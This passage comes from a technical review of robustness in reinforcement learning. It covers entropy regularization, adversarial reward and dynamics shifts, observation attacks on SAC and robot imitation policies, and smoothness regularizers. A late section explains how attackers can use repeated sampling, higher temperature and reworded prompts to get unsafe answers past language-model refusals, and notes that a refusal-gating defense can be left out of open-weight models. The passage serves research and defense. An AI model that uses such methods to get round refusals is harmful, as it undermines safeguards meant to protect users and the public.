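$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a)=\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

The last sum is never negative, and it is zero when q equals π. The most the adversary can take is therefore exactly alpha times the KL divergence, and it does so by choosing

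$$\Delta(a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The worst reward change within the budget lowers the rewards of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the others. So for any policy, expected reward under this change equals the original expected reward minus the KL penalty.

Suppose there are two actions with rewards 1 and 0. The best policy makes each action's probability proportional to e^{r/α}, which gives these results:

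| | Alpha = 1 | Alpha = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better action | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| Probability of the worse action | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| Better action's reward after the adversary's change | 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 | 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 |
| Worse action's reward after the adversary's change | 0 + 0.62 = 0.62 | 0 + 0.93 = 0.93 |

At either value of alpha, the adversary makes the two actions equally good, so the policy could not do better by changing its probabilities. At alpha 1, the policy is guaranteed a reward of 0.62. Against the same adversary, always taking the better action would guarantee only 0.31, and choosing by coin flip would guarantee 0.5. At alpha 0.1, the adversary can lower the better action's reward by only 0.07, so the policy gains little from randomizing and is almost deterministic.

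For tasks with many steps, Brekelmans and colleagues show that at each state the adversary cuts an action's reward by that action's advantage, calculated with the penalty included. In their small grid example, an agent earns 5 points for collecting a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water. A large alpha lets the agent withstand a strong adversary but lowers its guaranteed value, while a small alpha makes it behave almost like an agent trained without entropy.

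An earlier paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021), analyzed the entropy bonus directly, without a reference policy. The budget then forces the adversary to raise every reward. In the two-action example, it would set both rewards to 1.31, which is better than either true reward. Eysenbach and Levine therefore wrote that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to its own training reward, and that raising alpha shrinks the set of rewards it can handle. Brekelmans and colleagues trace both odd results to a missing constant, α log n. Subtracting it, here 0.69, lowers 1.31 to 0.62, and more regularization then means more robustness.

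### Reward errors outside the budget

An adversary that lowers one reward must raise another in the same state, because otherwise the sum in the budget exceeds 1. So if a designer forgets a penalty for one dangerous action but gets every other reward right, the guarantee does not cover the corrected reward, however large alpha is.

The warehouse cart has this problem. Its Q-values still favor the short aisle by 10 to 8.1 when a person is in it. If these values are treated as rewards for a single decision, a maximum-entropy policy with alpha 1 drives at the person 87 percent of the time. Raising alpha to 10 lowers this to 55 percent, and no value of alpha lowers it below half. A higher alpha makes the choice more random, but only a safety cost would make driving at the person the lower-valued action.

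### KL penalties toward a reference model

The derivation doesn't depend on the reference policy being uniform, so it holds for any reference. In language-model training with GRPO or DPO, the reference is usually the model from before that training began.

When the reference is not uniform, the adversary can take more from the rewards of rarer answers. The most it can take from an answer's reward is α log(1/π₀), where π₀ is the reference model's probability of giving that answer. Suppose a faulty reward model gives 1 point to a bizarre answer that the reference model produces once in a thousand attempts, and 0 to everything else. At α = 0.1, the trained model gives the bizarre answer 96 percent of the time, even though the adversary can take 0.69 from its reward, ten times as much as in the two-action example. At α = 0.2, the trained model gives that answer only 13 percent of the time. A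 KL penalty thus reduces the influence of high rewards for answers that the reference model would rarely give, which is a sensible precaution when the reward comes from fallible human judgments.

Keeping the trained model close to the reference model protects against bad answers only if the reference model rarely gives them. If the reference model produces a harmful answer half the time, the adversary can lower that answer's reward by at most 0.07 at alpha 0.1, so training gives little protection if that reward is wrong.

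TRPO caps the KL divergence between each new policy and the previous one, so many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started. The cap stabilizes training but doesn't give the finished policy the same guarantee.

### Changed dynamics

A policy also needs to cope when its actions have unexpected effects, for instance when wheels slip. Eysenbach and Levine proved a result for this case by turning changed dynamics into changed rewards. If an adversary makes a transition less likely than it was in training, this has much the same effect on the expected return as lowering the reward for that transition. After taking logarithms, they could apply their result on rewards. For a task of T steps with original dynamics p and reward r, they obtain

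$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal P}}J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T\big),\qquad \bar r=\tfrac{1}{T}\log r+\mathcal H[s'\mid s,a]$$

Here J is the maximum-entropy objective with alpha set to 1, the set on the left contains the changed dynamics the adversary may choose, and the last term is the entropy of the next state. The right side is a lower bound on worst-case performance, which maximum-entropy training raises.

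The guarantee holds for the designer's reward only if the policy is trained on the pessimistic reward r̄. This contains the logarithm of the designer's reward, which gives low rewards more weight: a fall from 1 to 0.01 lowers r̄ twice as much as a rise from 1 to 10 raises it. The logarithm also requires the designer's reward to be positive everywhere. A designer who uses negative rewards to punish collisions must therefore add a constant to every reward, which changes the differences between their logarithms. r̄ also includes the entropy of the next state, and computing it requires knowing the dynamics, unless they are equally random everywhere, in which case the term is constant and can be dropped. Running SAC on an ordinary reward still gives a guarantee, but for a different reward from the one the designer chose.

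The set of permitted dynamics is at least as large as the policy's entropy, summed over the run. A policy with 10 bits of entropy can withstand an adversary with a budget of at least 10, whether the adversary makes large changes in a few states or small ones in many. A nearly deterministic policy has almost no guaranteed budget, which is why Eysenbach and Levine stress that the protection appears only at relatively large entropy coefficients. They prove the bound for discrete actions, where entropy cannot be negative. When actions are continuous, as with a robot's motor commands, the entropy of a precise policy can fall below zero, and a bound of this kind then gives no guarantee.

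The set also leaves out some plausible disturbances. In a worked example with one moving quantity and normally distributed noise, the adversary may push the quantity off course only if it also makes the motion noisier. The theorem does not cover a steady push with unchanged noise, because its penalty would be infinite, but a heavier load or a worn wheel might produce such a push.

Entropy regularization cannot be fully equivalent to robustness against changes in the dynamics, the way it can be to robustness against changes in the reward. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple case in which every action in every state earns the same reward. Changing the dynamics then cannot change the return, so the correct adjustment for the worst case is zero. An entropy term depends only on the policy and the original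 dynamics and is generally not zero, so no such term can give the exact worst-case return for every reward.

### Obstacles, displaced pucks and shifted holes

Eysenbach and Levine also ran several experiments that isolate the effect of entropy well. In one, they used the same SAC code to train two policies to push a puck to a goal on an empty table with a simulated robot arm, changing only the entropy coefficient (0.01 for one and 0.00001 for the other). They then put a barrier of three small blocks across the usual route. The high-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got around the barrier, while the low-entropy policy had learned only one and almost always hit it.

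In another test, the puck jumped in a random direction after 20 steps. Policies trained with different entropy coefficients all did well without the jump, but only the one with the largest coefficient also did well with big jumps. This agrees with the theory, and it means a developer cannot assume a policy is robust just because it was trained with an entropy bonus.

In the most adversarial test, the policies had to fit a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the hole position where each policy would perform worst. When the hole shifted only slightly, both policies succeeded nearly every time. At shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimeters, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did.

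Adding noise to an ordinary policy did not produce the same benefit. In a navigation task with penalty zones near the start, the maximum-entropy policy moved precisely past the zones and became more random later, where there was room. It often got around a new L-shaped obstacle. An ordinary policy with noise added to its actions could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalty zones on the way.

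Their test of reward robustness is less informative. They scored each policy on the worst-case reward, which is the original reward minus the logarithm of the action's probability. Its average over the policy's actions equals the average reward plus the policy's entropy, which is close to what SAC maximizes in training. As expected, SAC scored better than an algorithm without an entropy bonus. This confirms that SAC optimizes its own objective, but not that the policy would perform well under the reward errors people actually make.

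The obstacle results also depend on sampling, because a policy that has learned many routes uses them only if it draws its actions at random. In deployment, SAC policies often take the mean action instead, which may remove much of the variety that helped the robot around the barrier.

### Why altered observations are different

The reward theorem and the dynamics theorem both assume that the policy observes the true state s. The adversary may change the rewards or the dynamics, but the policy still chooses actions from π(·|s), its action probabilities in that state. An attack on observations leaves the rewards and dynamics unchanged but gives the policy a false state h(s), so it chooses actions from π(·|h(s)) instead.

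The entropy bonus does not directly limit the difference between those two distributions, because it is computed separately for each state. The cart could choose the short aisle with probability 0.73 at a sensor reading of 0.49 and 0.27 at a reading of 0.51. The bonus would be the same at both readings, yet an attacker who moved the reading from 0.49 to 0.51 would make the short aisle the less likely choice.

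A false observation can be described as a change in dynamics, since the cart ends up somewhere that its intended action would not have taken it. But the size of the equivalent change depends on how much the policy's action probabilities shift, and neither theorem limits how far a small change in the reading can shift them. Sampling actions can soften the response to a changed input, but this effect comes from how the policy acts, not from the guarantees above.

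*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) separates two reasons why a policy may fail under false observations. The network's output may change abruptly when its input changes slightly, or the task may include choices that are best only when observations are accurate. In the paper's example of the second problem, a traveler can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog, however smoothly the traveler reacts to what he sees. Maximum-entropy training could plausibly help with this problem, because a policy that expects to act somewhat at random has a reason to prefer the wide bridge. It offers no such direct remedy for abrupt outputs.

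Nakanishi and colleagues build their defense on SAC and keep its entropy term, but add a separate term for an adversary that alters observations. They note that their reasoning would also apply without the entropy term.

Direct attacks on SAC support this distinction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked the observations of SAC policies on three simulated robots. They trained 11 policies per robot and reported the median one:

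| Robot | Attack budget | Return without attack | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,494 | 808 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,371 | 1,725 |
| Ant | 0.2 | 5,236 | −212 |

The SAC policies lost between about 60 percent and all of their return. Adding a smoothness regularizer to SAC raised the Walker policy's return under attack to 3,854 and slightly lowered its ordinary return. Both versions had the entropy bonus, so the bonus had not provided the robustness that the regularizer added.

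These losses are consistent with SAC's tolerance of random noise in the study by Liu, Lee and Sarkar, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful changes.

### Entropy and sensor noise in chaotic systems

No theorem covers altered observations, but entropy might still make a policy smoother indirectly. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this effect in two chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly. One is the Lorenz system, three equations that began as a simplified model of atmospheric convection. The other is the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which describes instabilities such as those in a flame front.

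The study used PPO throughout, so differences between algorithms could not affect the results. It trained ten policies at each of five entropy levels on accurate observations, then added random noise to the observations and measured how much the control cost rose. In the Lorenz system, the cost rose less as entropy increased across the whole range of levels. In the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky system, more entropy made the policies less sensitive to noise up to an intermediate level, and more sensitive beyond it.

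The entropy bonus in this experiment shrank steadily and reached zero a quarter of the way through training. After that, all the policies were trained on the same objective. The early bonus must therefore have had a lasting effect on the networks, perhaps by leading them to a different kind of solution.

Multiplying the norms of a network's weight layers gives an upper limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. In the Lorenz system, this product tended to fall as entropy rose. In the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky system, it fell and then rose again at the highest entropy level, as did the sensitivity to noise. This match suggests that entropy helps when it happens to produce a smoother policy, but a correlation across five entropy levels cannot establish the cause. Developers can also make a policy smoother with more direct methods.

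Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues tested only random noise, not worst-case observations. The best entropy coefficient in one of their systems was too high for the other, so raising it does not always help.

### When entropy favors the wrong state

Too much entropy can also make a policy fail when nobody is attacking it. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show how in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, using a task with two decisions. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1. At the start, a negative action leads to a good state and any other action leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point, and any other action loses 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point.

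The right plan is obviously to go to the good state and act precisely. But precision has a price under the maximum-entropy objective. In the good state the policy must stay within an interval of width 0.2, while in the bad state it can spread over the full width of 2. With alpha at 1, the two states are worth

$$V_{\text{good}}\approx 1+\log 0.2=-0.61,\qquad V_{\text{bad}}=-1+\log 2=-0.31$$

After discounting by 0.99, these values become −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one, so the bad state has the higher value. It earns 2 fewer points than the good state but allows 2.3 more units of entropy. SAC did learn to go to the bad state, while PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned the right plan. More training would not help SAC, because going to the bad state is the best plan under its objective.

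In this example, any alpha below about 0.87 restores the right order. No single value is safe in general, because shrinking the rewards brings the problem back. Zhang, Chang and Gao prove that adding extra states of this kind to any task with continuous actions can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task, without changing the policy that earns the most reward. They don't show how common such tasks are.

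Their experiments suggest that some realistic control problems do have this structure. They compared SAC, with alpha at 0.2, and PPO, without an entropy bonus, using five random seeds:

| Task | Better algorithm |
|---|---|
| Steering a fast vehicle along a path | PPO |
| Flying a quadrotor along a path | PPO |
| Walking with a small four-legged robot (OpenCat) | PPO |
| Balancing a two-link arm (Acrobot) | SAC |
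| Getting around a wall (Obstacle2D) | SAC |
| Hopping on one leg (Hopper) | SAC |

SAC learned to fly the quadrotor when the researchers simplified its controls, but always failed when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors. In the three tasks it lost, only a narrow range of actions works at critical moments. Once a vehicle has left the road for good, by contrast, all actions are about equally useless, so the policy can act at random and collect the entropy bonus. The objective can therefore overvalue states of irreversible failure.

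SAC and PPO differ in more than entropy, so comparing them cannot by itself show that entropy caused the difference in their results. To isolate its effect, the researchers trained a second value network on SAC's own data, leaving entropy out of the values. As the vehicle began to drift off its path, SAC's original values were higher for steering further away, whereas the values without entropy were higher for braking and turning back, as PPO did. Having SAC use the values without entropy wherever the two sets differed strongly mostly corrected its behavior in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. SAC's standard method of tuning alpha automatically helped in some of the difficult tasks, but SAC still did not outperform PPO. That method sets the same alpha for every state, although these tasks require more precision in some states than in others.

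The same distortion explains some of SAC's successes. In the task with the wall, moving straight toward the goal earns immediate reward but leads to a dead end. PPO got stuck there, while entropy kept SAC trying other directions long enough to find a way around. Whether a task penalizes imprecision or rewards exploration matters more than any general ranking of the two algorithms.

### Entropy over states

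The standard bonus rewards varied actions at each state, but a policy can vary its actions constantly and still follow one route. Ashlag and colleagues studied a bonus for the entropy of the states a policy visits over a run, which rewards spreading runs over several good routes.

This bonus, too, is provably equivalent to a game against an adversary that changes rewards. The adversary in the ordinary version reacts to the policy's action probabilities in each state, while this one knows how often the policy visits each state and can concentrate its changes on the most visited ones. When alpha is close to zero, it can lower the reward in any state by no more than a fixed amount. As alpha grows, only the average reduction is limited, so the adversary can lower rewards sharply in a few states. A policy that withstands this has to avoid depending on any one state.

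Ashlag and colleagues compared state entropy with action entropy in grid mazes and a puck-pushing task. For each kind, they used the largest coefficient that reduced ordinary performance by less than 5 percent and trained 25 policies with different random seeds. Policies trained with state entropy succeeded much more often when a large wall blocked part of the maze or a barrier blocked the puck's usual path, and they also did better when the goal moved. Policies trained with action entropy did slightly better when small obstacles were scattered across the maze. The state-entropy policies were also trained with some action entropy to stabilize training, so these results compare the combination with action entropy alone.

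The barrier result seems to conflict with Eysenbach and Levine's, in which an action-entropy policy often got a puck around an obstacle. The two experiments used different base algorithms, barriers and entropy coefficients, any of which could account for the difference. The 5 percent limit may matter most, because it rules out the large coefficients at which action entropy gives the most protection.

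State entropy also has limits. For changed dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues prove only a lower bound on performance, and adding action entropy weakens that bound, even though it often helped in their experiments. They also prove that either kind of entropy can make the worst outcomes of a random task arbitrarily worse, because neither favors a predictable route over a risky one with the same average return. This is a serious drawback when safety depends on avoiding rare disasters. Like action entropy, state entropy places no limit on how the policy responds to a false observation.

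State entropy is also hard to measure. The policy's action probabilities are available at every step, but the spread of visited states has to be estimated from whole runs. Halving the error takes about four times as many runs for action entropy and about a thousand times as many for state entropy in a ten-dimensional space, so developers usually measure the spread over a few chosen features. With too few runs, the bonus can have the opposite of its intended effect. If the training algorithm estimates entropy from one run at a time, the best way to raise the estimate is to take the longest possible route every time, which is deterministic and inefficient. In the puck task, policies trained with only four runs per estimate no longer had a clear advantage over those trained with action entropy when the barrier appeared. Their performance without the barrier hardly changed, so a developer who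 tested only that condition would have missed the problem.

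## Deterministic and stochastic policies

DQN, which did worst in the early comparisons, always takes the action with the highest estimated value. A tiny change in the input can make such a policy switch to a completely different action, whereas a policy that samples its actions changes their probabilities gradually. In some tasks, sampling provably limits the damage from false observations. But sampling also produces some bad choices even without an attack, and an attacker who can try repeatedly only needs to wait for one.

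### How a small change flips a greedy choice

Suppose a robot must turn left or right toward a target, and s is how far the target lies to its left, in meters. The Q-value of turning left exceeds the Q-value of turning right by 10s. A greedy policy takes the action with the higher Q-value, so it turns left whenever s is positive. A softmax policy turns left with probability

$$\pi(\text{left}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10s/\alpha}}$$

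where alpha sets how random the policy is, as in maximum-entropy training. The target is really 0.02 meters to the left, and an attacker changes the reading to −0.03. A wrong turn costs 0.2 points, so the average loss is 0.2 times the probability of turning right.

| Policy | Chance of left, true reading | Chance of left, false reading | Average loss, undisturbed | Average loss, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
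| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Softmax, alpha 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Softmax, alpha 1 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The attack completely reverses the greedy policy, and the softmax policy with an alpha of 0.1 does little better. The attack has little effect on the softmax policy with an alpha of 1, but that policy turns the wrong way 45 percent of the time even when its sensor is accurate.

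A stochastic policy loses more points when one action is more clearly better. If the target is 0.1 meters to the left, an attacker who can shift the reading by 0.05 meters cannot change the greedy policy's action, so the greedy policy loses nothing. The softmax policy with alpha at 1 turns right 27 percent of the time even without an attack, and loses 0.27 points on average. Which policy has the better worst case therefore depends on how often left and right are almost equally good.

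The example favors greedy policies in one respect, because its Q-values are correct. This attacker can flip the choice only within 0.05 meters of the tie, where a wrong turn loses at most 0.5 points. Training usually keeps only a network's average error small, so the network may have a narrow band, say around a reading of 1.03, where it wrongly rates turning right 5 points higher. An attacker who moves the reading from 1.00 to 1.03 then makes the robot lose 10 points. Sampling barely helps, since even with alpha at 1 the softmax policy turns right there 99 percent of the time.

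*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) gives a condition that rules out such bands. If the largest error anywhere is small, an attacker can flip the greedy choice only in a region about twice as wide as the attack budget, plus an amount that shrinks with the error. An earlier paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), supports this with a version of DQN trained to reduce an approximation of the largest error. So DQN's weakness may come from its objective as much as from its greedy choice.

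A softmax over smooth Q-values does give a guarantee. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, consider tasks where the rewards and dynamics change gradually with the state. For any tolerance κ, they prove that some policy satisfies both

$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)\le\frac{2\kappa}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{and}\quad\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s')\|_1\le\frac{|A|\log|A|\,L_Q}{\kappa}\,\|s-s'\|$$

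Here V\* is the best achievable value, |A| is the number of actions, and L_Q limits how fast the Q-values change. The left inequality limits the reward the policy gives up, and the right one limits how fast its action probabilities change. Halving κ halves the first limit but doubles the second, the same trade-off as in the table.

They also prove that if a policy's probabilities change at a rate of at most L, false observations within a budget of ε change its value by at most 2Lε/(1−γ)². The bound holds for any task but is loose. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, it is informative only if Lε is below 0.01, which means the attack barely changes the action probabilities.

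### A task with no best policy

Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave an example with three states arranged in a circle. At each step the policy either stays or moves to the next state. It earns 1 point for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may show the policy any state in place of the true one. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning a point at every step gives a discounted return of 100.

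Without an adversary, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3, which is worth 100 from any starting state. The adversary can make every action wrong by showing the policy state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. Any deterministic policy that stays on some observations and moves on others can be reduced to earning nothing in the same way, so the only deterministic policies that earn anything under attack are always staying and always moving.

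| Policy | Worst-case value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best undisturbed policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Stay or move by coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move 10 percent of the time | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Move on every tenth step | 61 | 66 | 64 |

The first four rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two follow from the same rules. If every run starts in state 1, the coin flip beats all the deterministic policies that Zhang and colleagues consider. If runs are equally likely to start in any state, always staying is better, averaging 67. They prove that no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin flip from every starting state.

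They also prove that this task has no optimal policy, meaning one that does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. To match the policy that always stays, an optimal policy would have to stay whenever it observes state 2 or 3. It would also have to move at least sometimes when it observes state 1, or it would earn nothing when it started there. But the adversary could then show it state 1 while it was in state 2 or 3, so it would sometimes leave and lose points. A developer who knows how often runs start in each state can still choose the policy with the best average score.

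The coin flip does well here because it ignores its observations, but a deterministic policy can ignore them too. The one in the last row counts its steps and moves on every tenth step, and it does better than the coin flip from all three states. The proofs don't cover it because they apply only to policies that act on the current observation alone. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that tasks with incomplete observations typically require policies that use their history, so memory may be a better defense than randomness.

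The adversary in this task is also unusually powerful. The 2024 paper on *Bellman Infinity-error* assumes instead that small perturbations don't change which action is best. Under that assumption, the policy that is best without perturbations is also best under attack, and a deterministic policy is enough. The assumption fails when two actions are almost equally good, as with the robot whose target is 0.02 meters to the left.

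### Randomness in training and in use

Engineers often switch off a policy's randomness after training, as with SAC. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) calls this common practice and describes stochastic controllers as often undesirable because they lack robustness, safety and traceability. This seems to contradict the three-state example, but a machine that occasionally takes an odd action is a hazard even without an attacker.

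*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a developer can train a policy with noise, switch the noise off at the end, and still get an optimal policy that satisfies its safety constraints. The proof does not cover attacks on the policy.

Switching off the noise also removes any protection that came from sampling. In the turning example, the softmax policy's most likely action is left at every positive reading and right at every negative one, whatever alpha is. If the robot always takes the most likely action, it follows the greedy policy, which the attack flips completely. Testing the sampled version therefore doesn't show how robust the robot will be if the developer deploys the greedy version.

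With continuous actions, such as motor commands, a deterministic policy does not have to jump this way, because its output can change slightly. The size of the change depends on the network, and developers can reduce it directly with a smoothness penalty.

Sampling may also make a stochastic policy look more robust than it is. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) points out that attack methods often compute the false observation from one action sampled from the policy, and it proposes an attack that shifts the whole distribution of actions instead. An attack based on a single sample may miss the most harmful direction.

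### Robots trained on demonstrations

Behavior cloning trains a robot to copy human demonstrations, much as SFT trains a language model to copy example answers. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five behavior-cloning methods that choose actions in quite different ways:

- Vanilla BC computes one action directly from the camera images.
- LSTM-GMM uses a network with memory, which outputs a probability distribution over actions.
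- Implicit behavior cloning (IBC) draws many candidate actions and picks the one its network rates as most like the demonstrator's.
- Diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it, step by step, into a sequence of actions.
- VQ-BET uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict codes that stand for short sequences of actions.

Kalra and colleagues call IBC and diffusion policy implicit methods and the other three explicit. They tested all five on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can to another bin (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square). In the white-box attack, they computed one pattern of pixel changes per policy, each at most a sixteenth of the brightness range, and added it to every image. The table gives success rates over 150 runs, before and after the attack.

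| Method | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| IBC | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Averaged over the five methods, success fell by 65 percent on Lift and by 98 percent on each of the other tasks. The implicit methods and VQ-BET were more robust than the other two, but only on Lift, the easiest task. IBC almost never succeeded on Can and Square in the first place, so its stable results there are not evidence of robustness.

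Kalra and colleagues conjecture that the implicit methods resist attack because they select actions partly at random, but their results offer this limited support. Diffusion policy and IBC both use randomness, yet on Lift diffusion policy lost 53 percent of its successes and IBC only 9 percent. LSTM-GMM also has a probabilistic output, and it failed every time, though it may be fragile for some other reason, since its success on Lift was only 41 percent with plain random noise added to the images. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the two implicit methods differ because the fixed pattern influences every refinement step of diffusion policy in the same direction, while IBC's many candidates give it some redundancy. This explanation relies on how each method computes its action, since randomness alone would not produce the gap.

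The attacks that transferred between methods also suggest that much of the weakness lies outside the step where a policy chooses its action. On Can and Square, patterns computed for diffusion policy did more damage to the other working methods than patterns transferred from any other method. One such pattern cut Vanilla BC's success on Can to 1 percent, compared with 72 percent under random noise. All five methods use the same type of network to process images. If the attack corrupts what that network extracts from the image, sampling an action afterwards cannot restore the lost information.

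Differences in attack strength may also matter. The attacker tried to increase each method's own training loss. For diffusion policy, this loss measures how well the network predicts added noise, which is only indirectly related to success at the task.

A cleaner experiment would attack the same trained diffusion network twice, once with fresh noise and once with fixed noise. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of such components across 28 behavior-cloning benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising*, but didn't test attacks. They attribute the success of diffusion policies and similar methods mainly to the combination of injected noise and step-by-step computation with training at each step. If robustness also depends on this combination, neither sampling nor architecture alone may explain it.

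### Repeated sampling from language models

An occasional bad action may cost a robot only a few points, but a single unsafe answer from a language model can be enough to cause harm, and a user can ask the same question many times. If the tries are independent and try i has probability p_i of producing an unsafe answer, the chance of at least one is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this formula to estimate risk when a model answers a very large number of queries. If a behavior has a 1 percent chance on each try, the chance that it occurs at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. That chance passes one half at the 69th try.

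This calculation assumes that the prompt has a 1 percent chance of getting an unsafe answer on each attempt. But a model that gives unsafe answers 1 percent of the time on average might always fail on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, and then repeating a prompt would gain the attacker nothing. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts do have a small but non-zero probability of getting an unsafe answer, including some that the model nearly always refuses. However, much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities.

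With greedy decoding, the model always produces its most likely next token, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a prompt that failed. The attacker can still search for new prompts. If one rewording in a thousand gets an unsafe answer, an attacker who tries 1,000 independent rewordings has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it with the same result every time.

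Developers use a setting called temperature to move between greedy decoding and very random sampling. It divides the model's scores before the softmax, just as alpha divides the Q-values. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured its effect on refusals in seven models. For each model, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each prompt. At a temperature of 1, between 3 and 17 percent of these prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. At a temperature of 2, between 14.5 and 38 percent did. Some of the prompts were harmless, so not all of these answers were unsafe.

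Single samples looked much better, with an average of 91.9 percent still refusals at temperature 2. If the other 8.1 percent were all breakthroughs and spread evenly across prompts, ten samples per prompt would have produced at least one breakthrough on 57 percent of prompts. The real figures are lower partly because failures cluster on certain prompts, and partly because incoherent answers lower the refusal rate but don't count as breakthroughs.

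Average compliance can even fall as the temperature rises. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, five times at each of four temperatures. The models' decisions to refuse, partly comply or comply varied between runs for 13 to 24 percent of the prompts at temperature 1, compared with 5 to 12 percent under greedy decoding. Yet full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3 percent, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. A safety test that reports only the average would make the higher temperature look safer, although an attacker who can keep the best of several answers benefits from the variation.

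Larsen's results also show that greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable in practice. Some of the variation at temperature 0 came from the judge model labeling answers inconsistently, but some probably came from tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. Such differences can change which option is chosen when two are nearly tied, as in the turning example.

A developer can also make only the decision whether to refuse deterministic, and leave the rest of the answer random. Howard and colleagues propose a method that starts a greedy answer and checks whether it opens like a refusal. If it does, the user gets that refusal. If not, the system discards the opening and samples an answer at the chosen temperature. At temperature 2, this preserved 98.3 percent of refusals and increased the typical response time for other prompts by 2 to 4 percent. The method offers no protection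 when the greedy answer is unsafe, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave the check out.

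## Smoothness regularizers

A smoothness regularizer penalizes a policy for large changes of action between nearly identical observations. An entropy bonus does not limit these changes, and sampling only reduces their effect. On several simulated robots, adding a smoothness regularizer made more difference under attack than the choice among PPO, DDPG and SAC.

### From smooth actions to a limit on lost return

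The usual measure of smoothness is Lipschitz continuity. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if, for any two inputs,

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|\le K\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

The smaller K is, the less the output can change for a given change in input. For the robot that must turn left or right toward a target, the softmax policy with alpha at 1 has a K of 2.5 per meter, so an attacker who shifts the reading by 0.05 meters can change the probability of turning left by at most 0.125. With alpha at 0.1, K is 25 and the limit for the same shift is 1.25, which is no constraint because a probability can't change by more than 1. The greedy policy jumps at zero, so it has no finite K.

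A function is globally Lipschitz if a single constant K bounds how fast its output changes across all inputs. Local Lipschitz continuity allows a different constant in each region, so a policy can be smooth in most places and still react sharply where the task requires it.

A limit on how much the actions change also limits the lost return. The total variation distance between two action distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Suppose that no false observation within the budget changes the policy's distribution by more than δ. Now imagine an undisturbed run and an attacked run that start in the same state. Their random choices can be paired so that, while the runs are still together, they pick different actions with probability at most δ at each step. Counting steps from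 zero, the chance that they have separated by step t is at most (t+1)δ. Before they separate, they earn the same rewards. Afterwards, their rewards at any step differ by at most twice R, the largest reward in absolute size. Adding up the discounted differences gives

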